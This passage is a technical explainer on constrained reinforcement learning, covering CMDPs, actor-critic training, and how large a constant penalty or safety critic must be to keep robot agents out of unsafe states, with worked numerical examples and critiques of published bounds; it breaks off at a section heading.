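# Constant penalties and safety critics in constrained reinforcement learning, and what they can guarantee

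## What is a constrained Markov decision process, and how does an actor-critic learn in one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program that controls a robot or a simulated body, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Constrained reinforcement learning also requires some measure of harm, such as the number of crashes, to stay within a limit. Its standard mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Many algorithms for solving CMDPs are actor-critic methods, in which one neural network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how good those actions are. Designers usually discourage harm either by subtracting a penalty from the reward or by adding a safety critic, a second estimator that predicts harm. How reliably either approach keeps the agent within the limit depends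 on what the limit requires and what information the agent has before it acts.

### A robot, a goal and some hazards

Suppose a small robot on a flat floor has to reach a marked goal and should stay out of circular patches along the way. Ray, Achiam and Amodei built this task as part of Safety Gym, a suite of simulated environments presented in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Each episode has a new random layout.

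A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such a task with five ingredients. The state $s$ is the current situation: where the robot is, how fast it moves, where the goal and the patches lie. The action $a$ is a command to turn or drive. The transition function $P(s'\mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$, and "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. The reward $r(s,a)$ is a number that the agent receives at each step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return:

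$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The expectation averages over everything random: the starting state, the transitions and the policy's own choices.

Suppose the robot receives a reward of 10 on reaching the goal and nothing before that, with $\gamma=0.9$. A straight route across a patch reaches the goal at $t=3$, for a return of $0.9^3\times 10=7.29$. A detour reaches it at $t=6$, for a return of 5.31. The straight route is better by reward alone, because $r$ does not depend on whether the robot crosses the patch.

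### The actor-critic loop

An agent that had the transition function could plan the best route. A model is a description of how actions change the state, either supplied by a designer or learned by the agent. Model-free methods learn from experienced transitions alone. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a model-free actor-critic that solved more than 20 simulated physics tasks with the same architecture and tuning choices. Its actor $\mu(s)$ turns a state into an action, and its critic $Q(s,a)$ estimates the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the actor. Training repeats four steps.

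1. Act. The actor outputs an action for the current state, and the program adds random noise so that the robot also tries neighbouring actions.
2. Store the transition. The program saves the state, action, reward and next state, $(s,a,r,s')$, in a replay buffer, a memory from which it later draws random batches.
3. Update the critic. For each transition in a batch the program computes the Bellman target $y=r+\gamma\,Q(s',\mu(s'))$, then adjusts the critic's weights to shrink the squared error $(Q(s,a)-y)^2$.
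4. Update the actor. The program adjusts the actor's weights so that $Q(s,\mu(s))$ rises.

The Bellman target adds the reward observed on one step to the critic's discounted estimate of the return from there on. On the straight route, the step into the goal has a target of 10, since nothing follows it. The step before it earns no reward, so its target is $0.9\times 10=9$, and the one before that has a target of 8.1. If the critic currently outputs 7 there, the update moves its output part of the way towards 8.1. Repeated updates spread the goal's value back along the route until the critic's estimate at the start approaches 7.29.

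The critic learns from targets that it helps to compute. To reduce this circularity, DDPG computes the targets with slow-moving copies of the actor and critic networks. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) applies DDPG to a simulated underwater vehicle that follows pipelines, and each update moves the copies 0.5% of the way towards the current networks.

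Step 4 uses the chain rule. Writing $\varphi$ for the actor's weights, the direction of improvement is

$$\nabla_\varphi J\approx\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu(s)}\,\nabla_\varphi\,\mu(s)\big]$$

The first factor is the slope of the critic's estimate as the action changes, and the second is how the action changes with the actor's weights. The actor is therefore trained to increase the critic's estimate of the return rather than the return itself, so where the critic is wrong, the actor learns the wrong action. Any critic that estimates harm has the same weakness.

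In other actor-critics, the actor still chooses actions and the critic still evaluates them, but the details differ. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), for example, describes an actor that outputs a probability distribution over actions and an objective that adds a bonus for keeping that distribution spread out.

### Adding a cost limit

A CMDP adds a cost function $c(s,a)$ and a cost limit $d$ that a human chooses. In Safety Gym the default cost is 1 for each step on which the robot does something unsafe, such as standing on a patch, and 0 otherwise. The problem becomes

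$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

and a designer can add further costs, each with its own limit. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Its concerns were those of engineering: Routledge, its publisher, describes a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, that minimises one cost while inequality constraints bound the others.

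Suppose the straight route keeps the robot on a patch at $t=1$ and $t=2$. Its discounted cost is then $0.9+0.81=1.71$, and the detour's is 0. With a limit of $d=0.5$, always taking the straight route violates the constraint, and always taking the detour stays 0.5 below the limit. The best policy chooses between the routes at random, taking the straight one in about 29% of episodes. This brings the expected cost to exactly 0.5 and raises the expected return from the detour's 5.31 to 5.89.

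An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state, but adding a constraint can make the best policy random and dependent on where the agent starts. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a two-state example in which the best stationary policy (one that depends only on the current state) is random, and its probabilities change with how likely the agent is to start in each state.

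For a small problem with known transitions, linear programming finds the optimal policy exactly. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the number of variables grows with the state and action spaces, so linear programming works only where one can list every state-action pair. That is impossible for a robot with continuous position and speed, so actor-critics are used instead.

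### Why keep cost out of the reward?

A designer could make the reward negative on the patches, but a penalty fixed in advance can be too small to prevent unsafe behavior. OpenAI's announcement of the *Safety Gym* benchmark (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. In the constrained version, the designer fixes the acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure has to find a fine that produces it.

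Ray and colleagues argue that no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right penalty before training, so the designer has to guess. A penalty that is too small yields unsafe behaviour, and one that is too large may prevent the agent from learning anything. Even a penalty that produces a safe final policy does not ensure safety during training. They add that safety requirements tend to saturate. Once cost falls below some level, reducing it further makes the system no safer in any useful sense, and a limit expresses that directly. They also conjecture that a learned cost such as "do not physically strike a human" would transfer between tasks better than a learned reward for assembling a particular product.

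The reward hypothesis of the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton holds that a reward signal can express all that people mean by goals and purposes. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* observes that this conflicts with the CMDP if it is read narrowly, as the claim that one reward function is enough for any problem. Any single reward of the form above has a deterministic optimal policy, but in the example of the randomising robot, the best policy under the limit was not deterministic.

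Separating the cost from the reward does not make the cost function correct. One objection to constrained reinforcement learning is that it moves the problem of specifying what people want out of the reward and into the cost, without solving it. Ray and colleagues reply that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can learn costs too. That is fair, but somebody still has to get the cost right. In Safety Gym, for example, the easier constrained version of the goal task includes a fragile vase, but hitting it adds nothing to the cost, so a policy with zero cost may break it every time.

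### Three strengths of constraint

The CMDP formula limits the average of $C=\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)$, the total discounted cost of a single episode. There are three requirements a designer might impose on $C$.

An expected-cost constraint requires the cost, averaged over episodes, to stay within the limit:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]\le d$$

A chance constraint requires the probability of exceeding the limit to stay at or below a stated level $\delta$:

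$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(C>d)\le\delta$$

An almost-sure constraint requires that an episode exceed the limit with probability zero:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(C\le d)=1$$

The robot that takes the straight route 29% of the time satisfies the first constraint with $d=0.5$. It violates the second for any $\delta$ below 0.29, and it violates the third.

When $d=0$, the chance constraint bounds the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, which is its most familiar form. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) calls this a joint chance constraint and lists it among seven common formulations. Some of the others apply the limit at every time step instead of to the episode's total. *Saute RL* (2022) defines its problem class by the almost-sure version.

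An almost-sure constraint implies the other two at the same limit. Between expected cost and chance the relation is looser. The probability of entering an unsafe state at least once can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{some } s_t \text{ is unsafe})\le\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{number of unsafe steps}]$$

A designer who wants at most a 5% chance of touching a patch can therefore demand an average of at most 0.05 unsafe steps per episode. This limit is sufficient but stricter than necessary. A robot that touches a patch in 2% of episodes and stays there for ten steps each time meets the 5% target, but it averages 0.2 unsafe steps per episode and so exceeds the limit. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) likewise note that in robot control a constraint on a suitable cost can imply the chance constraint,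 but the two formulations are not equivalent.

### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards?

Each of the three formulas describes a single policy, but training produces many policies in sequence. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the field's goal as satisfying constraints "during training and deployment", but doing so in one phase does not ensure doing so in the other. A robot may finish training with a policy that never touches a patch, after thousands of episodes in which it did. The noise in step 1 of the loop can push the robot onto a patch even when the actor's choice was safe, and a model-free critic with no other information can learn that a patch is costly only from transitions that include the cost.

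Whether constraint violations during learning matter depends on where the learning happens. Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation and moved them to a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Crazyflie drone without further training on the hardware, so violations during learning damaged nothing. If a factory arm learns beside people, a violation could injure someone.

Ray and colleagues therefore evaluate the finished policy and the training run separately. For the finished policy, they report average return and average cost per episode. For training, they report the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs divided by the total number of training steps. A run with 20,000 unsafe steps in a million has a cost rate of 0.02, or an average of 20 unsafe steps per episode if episodes last 1,000 steps. They acknowledge that the cost rate doesn't distinguish a run with large swings in cost from a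 steady one with the same average. The metric in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) partly addresses this by distinguishing prolonged violations from occasional ones.

### Two ways to enforce the limit

An actor-critic climbs a single objective, so something has to bring the cost into it. The usual device is to combine return and cost:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),\qquad\lambda\ge 0$$

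The bracket is the excess over the cost limit, and the multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of excess. With $\lambda=1$ the robot's straight route scores $7.29-1.21=6.08$ and the detour scores $5.31+0.5=5.81$, so the straight route is still better. With $\lambda=2$ the scores are 4.87 and 6.31, so the detour is better. For a fixed $\lambda$ the term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so maximising $L$ is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r-\lambda c$, and the rest of the loop stays the same. A designer can hold $\lambda$ constant or let an algorithm adjust it during training.

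The other route is to learn a separate estimate of harm. A second critic $Q_c(s,a)$ trains on the same stored transitions as the first, with cost in place of reward in its target: $y_c=c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',\mu(s'))$. Yu and colleagues use this arrangement in their actor-critic for CMDPs, with separate value estimates for reward and cost, each with its own error signal. The two routes can be combined by using the cost critic's output as the penalty term in the actor's update. A program can also check the cost critic's estimate before the robot moves and reject an action whose predicted cost is too high, whereas a penalty alone changes behaviour only through later updates to the policy, and its size limits how much.

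## How large must a constant penalty be to keep an agent out of unsafe states?

The size of a penalty is easiest to work out when the agent must never fail, as when a car must never hit a pedestrian. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues treat this requirement as an extreme case of the CMDP, in which the cost limit is zero or every failure has infinite cost. A learning program needs a finite penalty, so a designer has to know whether any finite penalty is large enough and, if so, how to find it.

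### Where failure is already certain

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, cannot steer, and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 2.5 seconds and 25 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead, the car has not yet hit anyone, but the driver can no longer prevent a collision. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, use a car in this position to illustrate an irrecoverable state, which is not itself a failure but leads to one whatever actions are taken.

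Control theorists describe the same boundary in terms of the safe states. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) uses the viability kernel, the set of all states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. At 20 metres per second, the car is inside the kernel if the pedestrian is more than 25 metres away. At 10 metres per second, the distance must be more than 6.25 metres. An agent that leaves the kernel has either failed or entered an irrecoverable state.

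A designer can usually say what counts as a failure, but listing the irrecoverable states is much harder because it requires knowing how the car responds to its brakes. Thomas and colleagues do not require such a list. They penalize only the failure itself, so the critic's updates have to carry the penalty back to the last moment when braking would have helped. Each step back multiplies the penalty by $\gamma$, and the agent may still be earning reward for driving fast during those steps. A penalty that is large enough at impact can therefore be too small when the agent still has time to brake.

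### Deriving a sufficient penalty

Thomas and colleagues modify the task so that an agent that reaches a failure state stays there forever and receives a reward of $-C$ on every step. Here $C$ is a constant chosen before training, not the total episode cost it stood for earlier. In all other states, the reward lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. They assume that the dynamics are deterministic, so each action in a given state has exactly one outcome, and that failure follows an irrecoverable state within $H$ steps, whatever the agent does.

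Now compare two actions in a state where the agent still has a choice. The unsafe action makes failure inevitable. At best the agent earns $r_{\max}$ on each of the next $H$ steps and pays $C$ on every step after that. Adding up the discounted rewards and payments shows that the value of the unsafe action cannot exceed

$$\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}\,r_{\max}\;-\;\frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}\,C$$

The safe action keeps the agent in the viability kernel, where it can avoid failure for ever. At worst it earns $r_{\min}$ on every step, which is worth $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The safe action is certain to have the higher value if the best unsafe outcome is worse than the worst safe one:

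$$r_{\max}(1-\gamma^H)-C\gamma^H<r_{\min}$$

Moving the penalty to one side and dividing by $\gamma^H$ gives their Lemma 3.1:

$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^H}-r_{\max}$$

With such a $C$, an optimal policy for the modified task never takes an unsafe action where a safe one exists.

Paying $C$ on every step for ever is equivalent to a single payment of $C/(1-\gamma)$ on arrival, which is easier to compare with the rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1 the thresholds are:

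| Longest delay $H$ | $C$ at $\gamma=0.99$ | Single payment at $\gamma=0.99$ | $C$ at $\gamma=0.999$ | Single payment at $\gamma=0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.11 | 10.6 | 0.010 | 10.1 |
| 100 steps | 1.7 | 173 | 0.11 | 105 |
| 500 steps | 151 | 15,120 | 0.65 | 649 |

Without discounting, the one-time penalty would only have to exceed $H$, the most reward that the agent can collect before it fails. Discounting raises the required penalty. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a delay of 500 steps, less than 1% of the penalty's value remains when the agent decides, so the designer has to make the penalty more than 150 times larger to compensate.

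In the car example, $H$ is at most 25 if the program makes ten decisions per second, because the car stops within 2.5 seconds. The threshold for $C$ is then 0.29. If the program makes a hundred decisions per second in the same situation and the designer leaves $\gamma$ at 0.99, the 2.5 seconds take 250 steps and the threshold rises to 11.3.

The proof has a small off-by-one error. In the assumption, $H$ starts at the irrecoverable state, but the sum starts one step earlier, at the action that leads there, so the exponent should be $H+1$. This correction raises the threshold for a ten-step delay from 0.106 to 0.117.

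The bound also explains why ending the episode at a failure may not discourage failure. Doing so amounts to setting $C=0$. If the agent loses 1 on every step until it reaches a goal, a common way to make it hurry, then $r_{\min}=-1$, and the bound requires a $C$ above 1 even when failure is immediate. With a smaller $C$, the agent can lose less by crashing than by continuing to the goal.

The lemma compares the best unsafe case with the worst safe one, so a smaller penalty may well be enough in a particular task. The lemma also describes an optimal policy, which an agent approaches only after training, so it does not limit the number of crashes before then.

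### Can the penalty be too large?

Massiani and colleagues ask when the best policy for a penalised task is also the best policy for the original constrained task. The agent in their version pays a single penalty $K$ at failure. They prove that there is a finite threshold $K^*$ above which every optimal policy is both safe and as good as any safe policy can be. In discrete time the threshold is

$$K^*=\frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R_{\text{out}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{r_{\text{leave}}-r_{\text{stay}}}{\gamma}-V_{\text{low}}\right]$$

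Here $T$ is the longest possible time to failure from outside the viability kernel, and $R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward available outside it. $r_{\text{leave}}$ is the highest reward for a step that ends outside the kernel, and $r_{\text{stay}}$ is the lowest reward for a step that stays inside it. $V_{\text{low}}$ is the value of the best safe policy from the least favourable state in the kernel. For rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.99$, a ten-step delay and $V_{\text{low}}=0$, the formula gives 12.7. The lemma of Thomas and colleagues gives a one-time penalty of 10.6 for the same case, because the steps around the failure are counted differently in the two proofs.

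Any $K$ above the threshold works equally well in theory. An agent that starts inside the kernel and follows a safe policy never incurs the penalty, so its return doesn't depend on $K$. Raising $K$ further only lowers the value of policies that enter unsafe states, which were already worse.

The result assumes that the dynamics are deterministic, rewards are bounded, the agent starts inside the kernel, and one number $T$ bounds the time to failure from every state outside the kernel. Massiani and colleagues point out that the last condition fails for many of the smooth continuous-time models that control engineers use, in which a state just outside the kernel can take arbitrarily long to fail. The condition holds automatically once a program divides the states and actions into a finite grid.

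The first example is a robot that moves at 0.2 units per unit of time along a shelf 1 unit long. Under a deliberately bad reward function, the robot loses 1 point per unit of time while it is on the shelf, gains 1 point per unit of time while it falls, and gets nothing once it reaches the far end. Its best safe course is to walk to the far end, but without a penalty it earns more by stepping off the ledge. The example uses continuous time, with a horizon $\tau$ in place of $\gamma$, so a reward at time $t$ is multiplied by $e^{-t/\tau}$. For $\tau=1$, the smallest sufficient penalty is 4.4 if the fall lasts 1 unit of time, 13.7 if it lasts 2, and 295 if it lasts 5.

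A more far-sighted agent sometimes needs a larger penalty. In this example, with a fall of 1 unit, the threshold drops from 27 at $\tau=0.25$ to 4.4 at $\tau=1$, then rises to 5.4 at $\tau=10$. A very short-sighted robot gives the penalty little weight, while a very far-sighted one counts all the points it would lose by walking to the far end, which makes falling more attractive. With no discounting, the threshold is 6, which is five points for the walk plus one for the reward of falling.

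Their second example is a simplified satellite that must stay between two heights. They compute its value functions exactly on a grid of 401 by 301 states with $\gamma=0.6$. If the only reward is 1 point for resting at the target height, any penalty above zero is enough, because a satellite that is about to crash can't earn that reward. If the satellite instead earns 1 point for being near the target height at any speed, it can collect the reward while leaving radio range at high speed, and the penalty has to be 111. A reward function that subtracts points for high speed and for using the thruster needs a penalty of 136. The reward function therefore matters as much as the penalty. Making reward available only inside the kernel reduces the penalty needed. Rewarding something that only resembles success can require a penalty a hundred times as large as the reward.

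A designer can seldom compute $K^*$, because the formula contains the value of the best safe policy, and finding that value would mean solving most of the problem. The theorem allows an enormous penalty, but it concerns exact optimal policies, and an actor-critic learns with approximate ones. Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large penalty can cause poor exploration and an ill-conditioned problem, in which small errors in one quantity outweigh the others. For example, with rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, no policy can earn a return above 100. If the penalty is 15,120, as in the table, a critic that misjudges it by 1% is wrong by 151, which is more than that maximum return.

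A neural network also shares its weights across states, so an update that lowers the estimate for a state just past the edge of the shelf may also lower the estimate for the last safe state before it. In the exact theory those two values are independent. Massiani and colleagues therefore leave open whether a finite penalty guarantees safety once neural networks represent the values and the policy. Thomas and colleagues saw a milder version of the trade-off in their experiments with a learned model. Larger values of $C$ led to substantially fewer violations, but the agent learned to earn reward more slowly.

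### When chance can cause a failure

In a deterministic world each action is either safe or unsafe, but when outcomes are random, some actions only make failure more likely. Oh and colleagues define the counterpart of the viability kernel for this setting as the largest set of states within which some policy can keep the agent forever with probability one. An action is safe only if every next state it could produce lies in the set. If a gust of wind can blow a robot off the shelf from any position, the set is empty and no policy can guarantee that the robot will never fail. A penalty can then at best minimise the probability of failure.

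When no policy can rule out failure, a larger penalty can also do harm. Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast corridor, with a return of 10 and a 2% chance of falling down a staircase, or a slower one, with a return of 5 and a 1% chance of falling. It can also stay where it is, with a return of 0 and a 0.9% chance that somebody knocks it down the stairs. With a single penalty $K$ for falling, the slower corridor is better than the fast one once $0.01K$ exceeds 5, so for $K$ above 500. Above 5,000, the best policy is to stay put. Raising the penalty from 1,000 to 10,000 therefore lowers the chance of a fall only from 1% to 0.9%, and the robot stops making deliveries. Massiani and colleagues expect this kind of loss whenever failure is unavoidable, and they recommend a constraint that allows some bounded risk instead.

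For an agent to prefer the safer of two policies, the penalty must exceed the difference in return divided by the difference in failure probability. If the riskier policy earns 1 point more and its failure probability is higher by one in a million, the penalty must exceed a million points.

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension of their lemma to random dynamics, where small differences in risk are also a problem. They call an action $p$-irrecoverable if the agent will fail with probability at least $p$ whatever it does afterwards, and they assume that after such an action failure comes within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. One of their two lower bounds for $C$ has $q\gamma^H-p$ as its denominator, so it makes sense only if $q\gamma^H$ is greater than $p$. But they also remark that $q$ cannot exceed $p$, which makes the denominator negative, and with non-negative rewards no positive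 penalty then satisfies the inequality. An action that counts as safe may still fail with a probability just under $p$, so raising the penalty lowers its value as well as that of the irrecoverable action. The extension can work only if there is a clear gap in risk between the actions that count as safe and the rest.

### The Minmax penalty

In *ROSARL* (short for "reward-only safe reinforcement learning"), Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) tried to write the necessary penalty as a formula for random environments. They wanted to avoid using a separate cost function. Their tasks have no discounting, and every episode ends in either a safe goal or an unsafe terminal state. They call a policy safe if it minimizes the probability of an unsafe ending from every starting state. A policy that is safe by this definition may still fail often if no other policy does better.

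Their formula uses two properties of the environment. The diameter $D$ is the largest expected number of steps to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish. The controllability, written $\kappa$ here, measures how much the choice of policy affects safety:

$$\kappa=\min_{\pi_1\neq\pi_2}\;\max_s\;\big|\Pr\nolimits_{\pi_1}(\text{safe ending from }s)-\Pr\nolimits_{\pi_2}(\text{safe ending from }s)\big|$$

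The Minmax penalty is the reward that replaces the ordinary one on entering an unsafe state:

$$\bar R=\min\Big\{r_{\min},\;(r_{\min}-r_{\max})\frac{D}{\kappa}\Big\}$$

The fraction has the same form as the threshold for the delivery robot. An unsafe policy can gain at most about $(r_{\max}-r_{\min})D$ in task reward, and it lowers the probability of a safe ending by at least $\kappa$. According to Theorem 1 in the 2023 version, every optimal policy is safe if the reward at unsafe states is below $\bar R$ and unsafe if it is above $\bar R$.

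Their example is a chain with a start $s_0$, an unsafe state $s_1$, an intermediate state $s_2$ and a goal $s_3$. The agent loses 1 point for each ordinary step. From $s_0$, action $a_1$ leads to $s_2$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and to $s_1$ with probability $\varepsilon$, while action $a_2$ swaps these probabilities. From $s_2$, either action reaches the goal with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise leaves the agent in $s_2$.

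With no noise ($\varepsilon=0$), the safe route takes two steps and loses 2 points, while $a_2$ leads immediately to the unsafe state. If the agent loses only 1 point for entering the unsafe state, as for any other step, the best policy is to go straight there. The reward at $s_1$ must be below $-2$ to make the safe route better. The formula gives the same threshold, since $D=2$ and $\kappa=1$.

With $\varepsilon=0.25$ the formula no longer matches the true threshold. The diameter is still 2 and the controllability is $1-2\varepsilon=0.5$, so the formula gives $-4$. A trip to the goal through $s_2$ takes one step plus, on average, $1/0.75$ more, for an expected return of about $-2.33$. Action $a_1$ gives a 75% chance of that trip and a 25% chance of the unsafe state, and $a_2$ gives the reverse. So $a_1$ is better as soon as the reward at $s_1$ is below $-2.33$. A reward of $-3$ therefore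 produces a safe policy, although by the theorem's second claim it should produce an unsafe one. The gap widens as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0.5, because the true threshold approaches $-3$ while the formula's value goes to minus infinity.

The definition of controllability has a more basic problem. It takes the minimum over all pairs of different policies, so it equals zero whenever two different policies are equally safe. This happens in the chain, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ have the same effect in $s_2$, so policies that differ only in their action there have identical risks. Read literally, the definition gives the chain a controllability of zero at every noise level, and the formula divides by zero. Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoid this by counting only two "relevant" policies, but the definition contains no such condition. They also state that every deterministic task has a controllability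 of 1, but any deterministic maze with two safe routes to the goal has a controllability of 0.

The natural repair is to compare only policies that differ in safety. The values of $\kappa$ for the chain remain valid under this change. But in a large environment, the smallest difference in risk between two such policies may be tiny, and the diameter may be huge because it includes policies that take as long as they can while still being certain to finish. The repaired penalty would be sufficient but, in many environments, far too large to use.

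Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) restated the theorem in a later version of *ROSARL*, where the Minmax penalty is the smallest penalty that makes optimal policies safe regardless of the task rewards. The diameter and controllability give only a lower and an upper bound on it. These bounds no longer imply that every smaller penalty fails, the claim that the chain contradicts. *ROSARL* also proves that estimating the Minmax penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does this efficiently in every case.

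### Learning the penalty from the critic

Computing $D$ and $\kappa$ would mean evaluating every policy, so the algorithm in *ROSARL* does neither. It starts from the observation that $r_{\min}D$ and $r_{\max}D$ resemble the lowest and highest values that a policy could have, and it sets the controllability to 1. The agent then keeps a running record of four numbers, all starting at zero: the lowest and highest rewards it has received, and the lowest and highest values that its critic has estimated. After each step it recomputes

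$$\bar R=\min\{r_{\min},\;V_{\min}-V_{\max}\}$$

and when it enters an unsafe state, it learns from $\bar R$ in place of the actual reward. Everything else in the learning algorithm stays as it was. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, keep the same idea and use the difference between the lowest and highest estimated state values as the penalty.

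The penalty is no longer strictly constant, since it grows during training. Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that this growth makes up for leaving out controllability, because each accidental failure lowers the critic's estimates, which raises the penalty. A rough calculation partly supports them. Suppose that from the most dangerous state the agent fails with probability $f$ on the next step, and ignore the other rewards. The critic's estimate there approaches $f\bar R$, so the rule settles at $\bar R=-V_{\max}/(1-f)$. With $V_{\max}=1$, the penalty is 2 when $f$ is 0.5 and 10 when $f$ is 0.9. If failure is certain, as in an irrecoverable state, the penalty keeps growing in an undiscounted task. The rule therefore responds to the danger of the worst state the agent has visited, which can be very different from the quantity the theorem requires, the difference in risk between policies.

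The first test is a small grid with one lava square, where reaching the goal earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.1. A random action replaces the agent's own with probability 0.25. Among fixed penalties from 0 to 5, the large ones slowed learning and the small ones produced policies that ended in the lava, while the learned penalty gave a reasonable balance. When the probability of a random action was raised from 0 to 0.5, the agent learned a larger penalty and took longer, safer routes. It still failed more often, because it starts next to the lava.

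The larger test uses the Safety Gym goal task, modified so that any contact with a hazard ends the episode with a reward of $-1$. The learned penalty was added to TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), which limits how far each update can move the policy. This was compared with plain TRPO and two constrained methods with a cost limit of zero: TRPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a multiplier on the cost during training, and CPO (constrained policy optimisation), which takes the limit into account in every update. Each method trained for nearly ten million steps with ten random seeds, in episodes of at most 1,000 steps.

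The paper plots its results as curves and gives no table of final values. All three comparison methods earned high returns but kept failing at a relatively high rate, because they had learned short, risky dashes towards the goal. Plain TRPO had the most total failures, followed by TRPO-Lagrangian and then CPO, on a scale that runs to 17,500. The learned penalty led to far fewer failures but lower returns. In another task, with a single large hazard, replacing up to half of the agent's actions with random ones had little effect on its failure rate or return across five seeds.

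These results show that a suitable penalty can do better than two well-known constrained algorithms when each failure ends the episode, but not that the estimator finds an especially good penalty. The only fixed penalty in the Safety Gym comparison is the reward of $-1$ that all the methods start from, so plain TRPO with a fixed penalty of 5 or 10 might have done as well.

The advantage also depends on the episode ending when the robot touches a hazard. In the original Safety Gym task the robot carries on, and episodes always last 1,000 steps. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested this version too, applying the penalty on every unsafe step and giving the constrained methods their usual cost limit of 25. Their agent still had the fewest unsafe steps but struggled to earn reward, which they attribute to the task falling outside their theory. The comparison of unsafe steps is also not quite fair,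 because the cost limit allowed the other methods 25 per episode.

### What the designer would have to know

The designer chooses $\gamma$ and writes the reward function, so $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are known or easy to bound. The other quantities in these formulas depend on the dynamics, and a model-free agent starts without knowing any of them. They are the longest delay before an unavoidable failure, the boundary of the viability kernel, the value of the best safe policy inside it, the diameter, and the differences in risk between policies.

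The agent can try to estimate these quantities from experience, but it may underestimate the delay. $H$ is the longest that any sequence of actions could postpone a failure, and the agent sees only how long its own actions postponed the failures it had. Its longest observed delay can therefore be shorter than $H$ but never longer. If it observes 100 steps and the true figure is 200, then with $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1 it will set $C$ just above 1.7 when the bound requires 6.5. It also has to crash to observe any delay at all. Thomas and colleagues treat the horizon as a setting to tune and use ten steps in all their experiments, noting that it should ideally exceed the true delay, which they do not know. An engineer who has measured the car's brakes can do better, because they know that 25 steps is enough at ten decisions per second.

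## Can a constant penalty hold an agent to a cost limit?

When an agent must never fail, any penalty above the threshold works, at least in theory. A cost limit above zero is harder to handle with a constant penalty, because too large a weight on the cost makes the agent give up reward to avoid costs the designer would accept. The designer needs a weight $\lambda$ for which the best policy under the reward $r-\lambda c$ is also the best policy within the limit, and in some CMDPs no weight makes that policy the only best one.

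### Why the best policy may have to randomise

The reason is easiest to see through the occupancy measure of a policy, which gives the share of its discounted time that the agent spends taking each action in each state:

$$\nu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,\;a_t=a)$$

The shares add up to 1. The expected return is the sum of each share times the reward for that state and action, divided by $1-\gamma$. The same formula with costs in place of rewards gives the expected cost. Both are therefore linear in $\nu$, although neither is linear in the policy's probabilities. Dividing $\nu(s,a)$ by the total share of state $s$ gives the policy's probability of taking action $a$ in that state.

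Not every set of shares is possible, because the agent can be in a state only if it started or arrived there. For a finite problem, these conditions are linear equations, and their solutions form a flat-sided convex shape whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. A linear function on such a shape reaches its maximum at a corner, which is why an ordinary MDP has a deterministic optimum. The penalised problem has one too, because subtracting $\lambda c$ from the reward gives another linear function on the same shape.

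A cost limit cuts through the shape, and the best remaining point can lie on the cut, between two of the original corners. A policy at such a point randomises. In the robot example with a limit of 0.5, these corners are the straight route and the detour, and the cut crosses the line between them 29% of the way from the detour to the straight route.

### A two-state example

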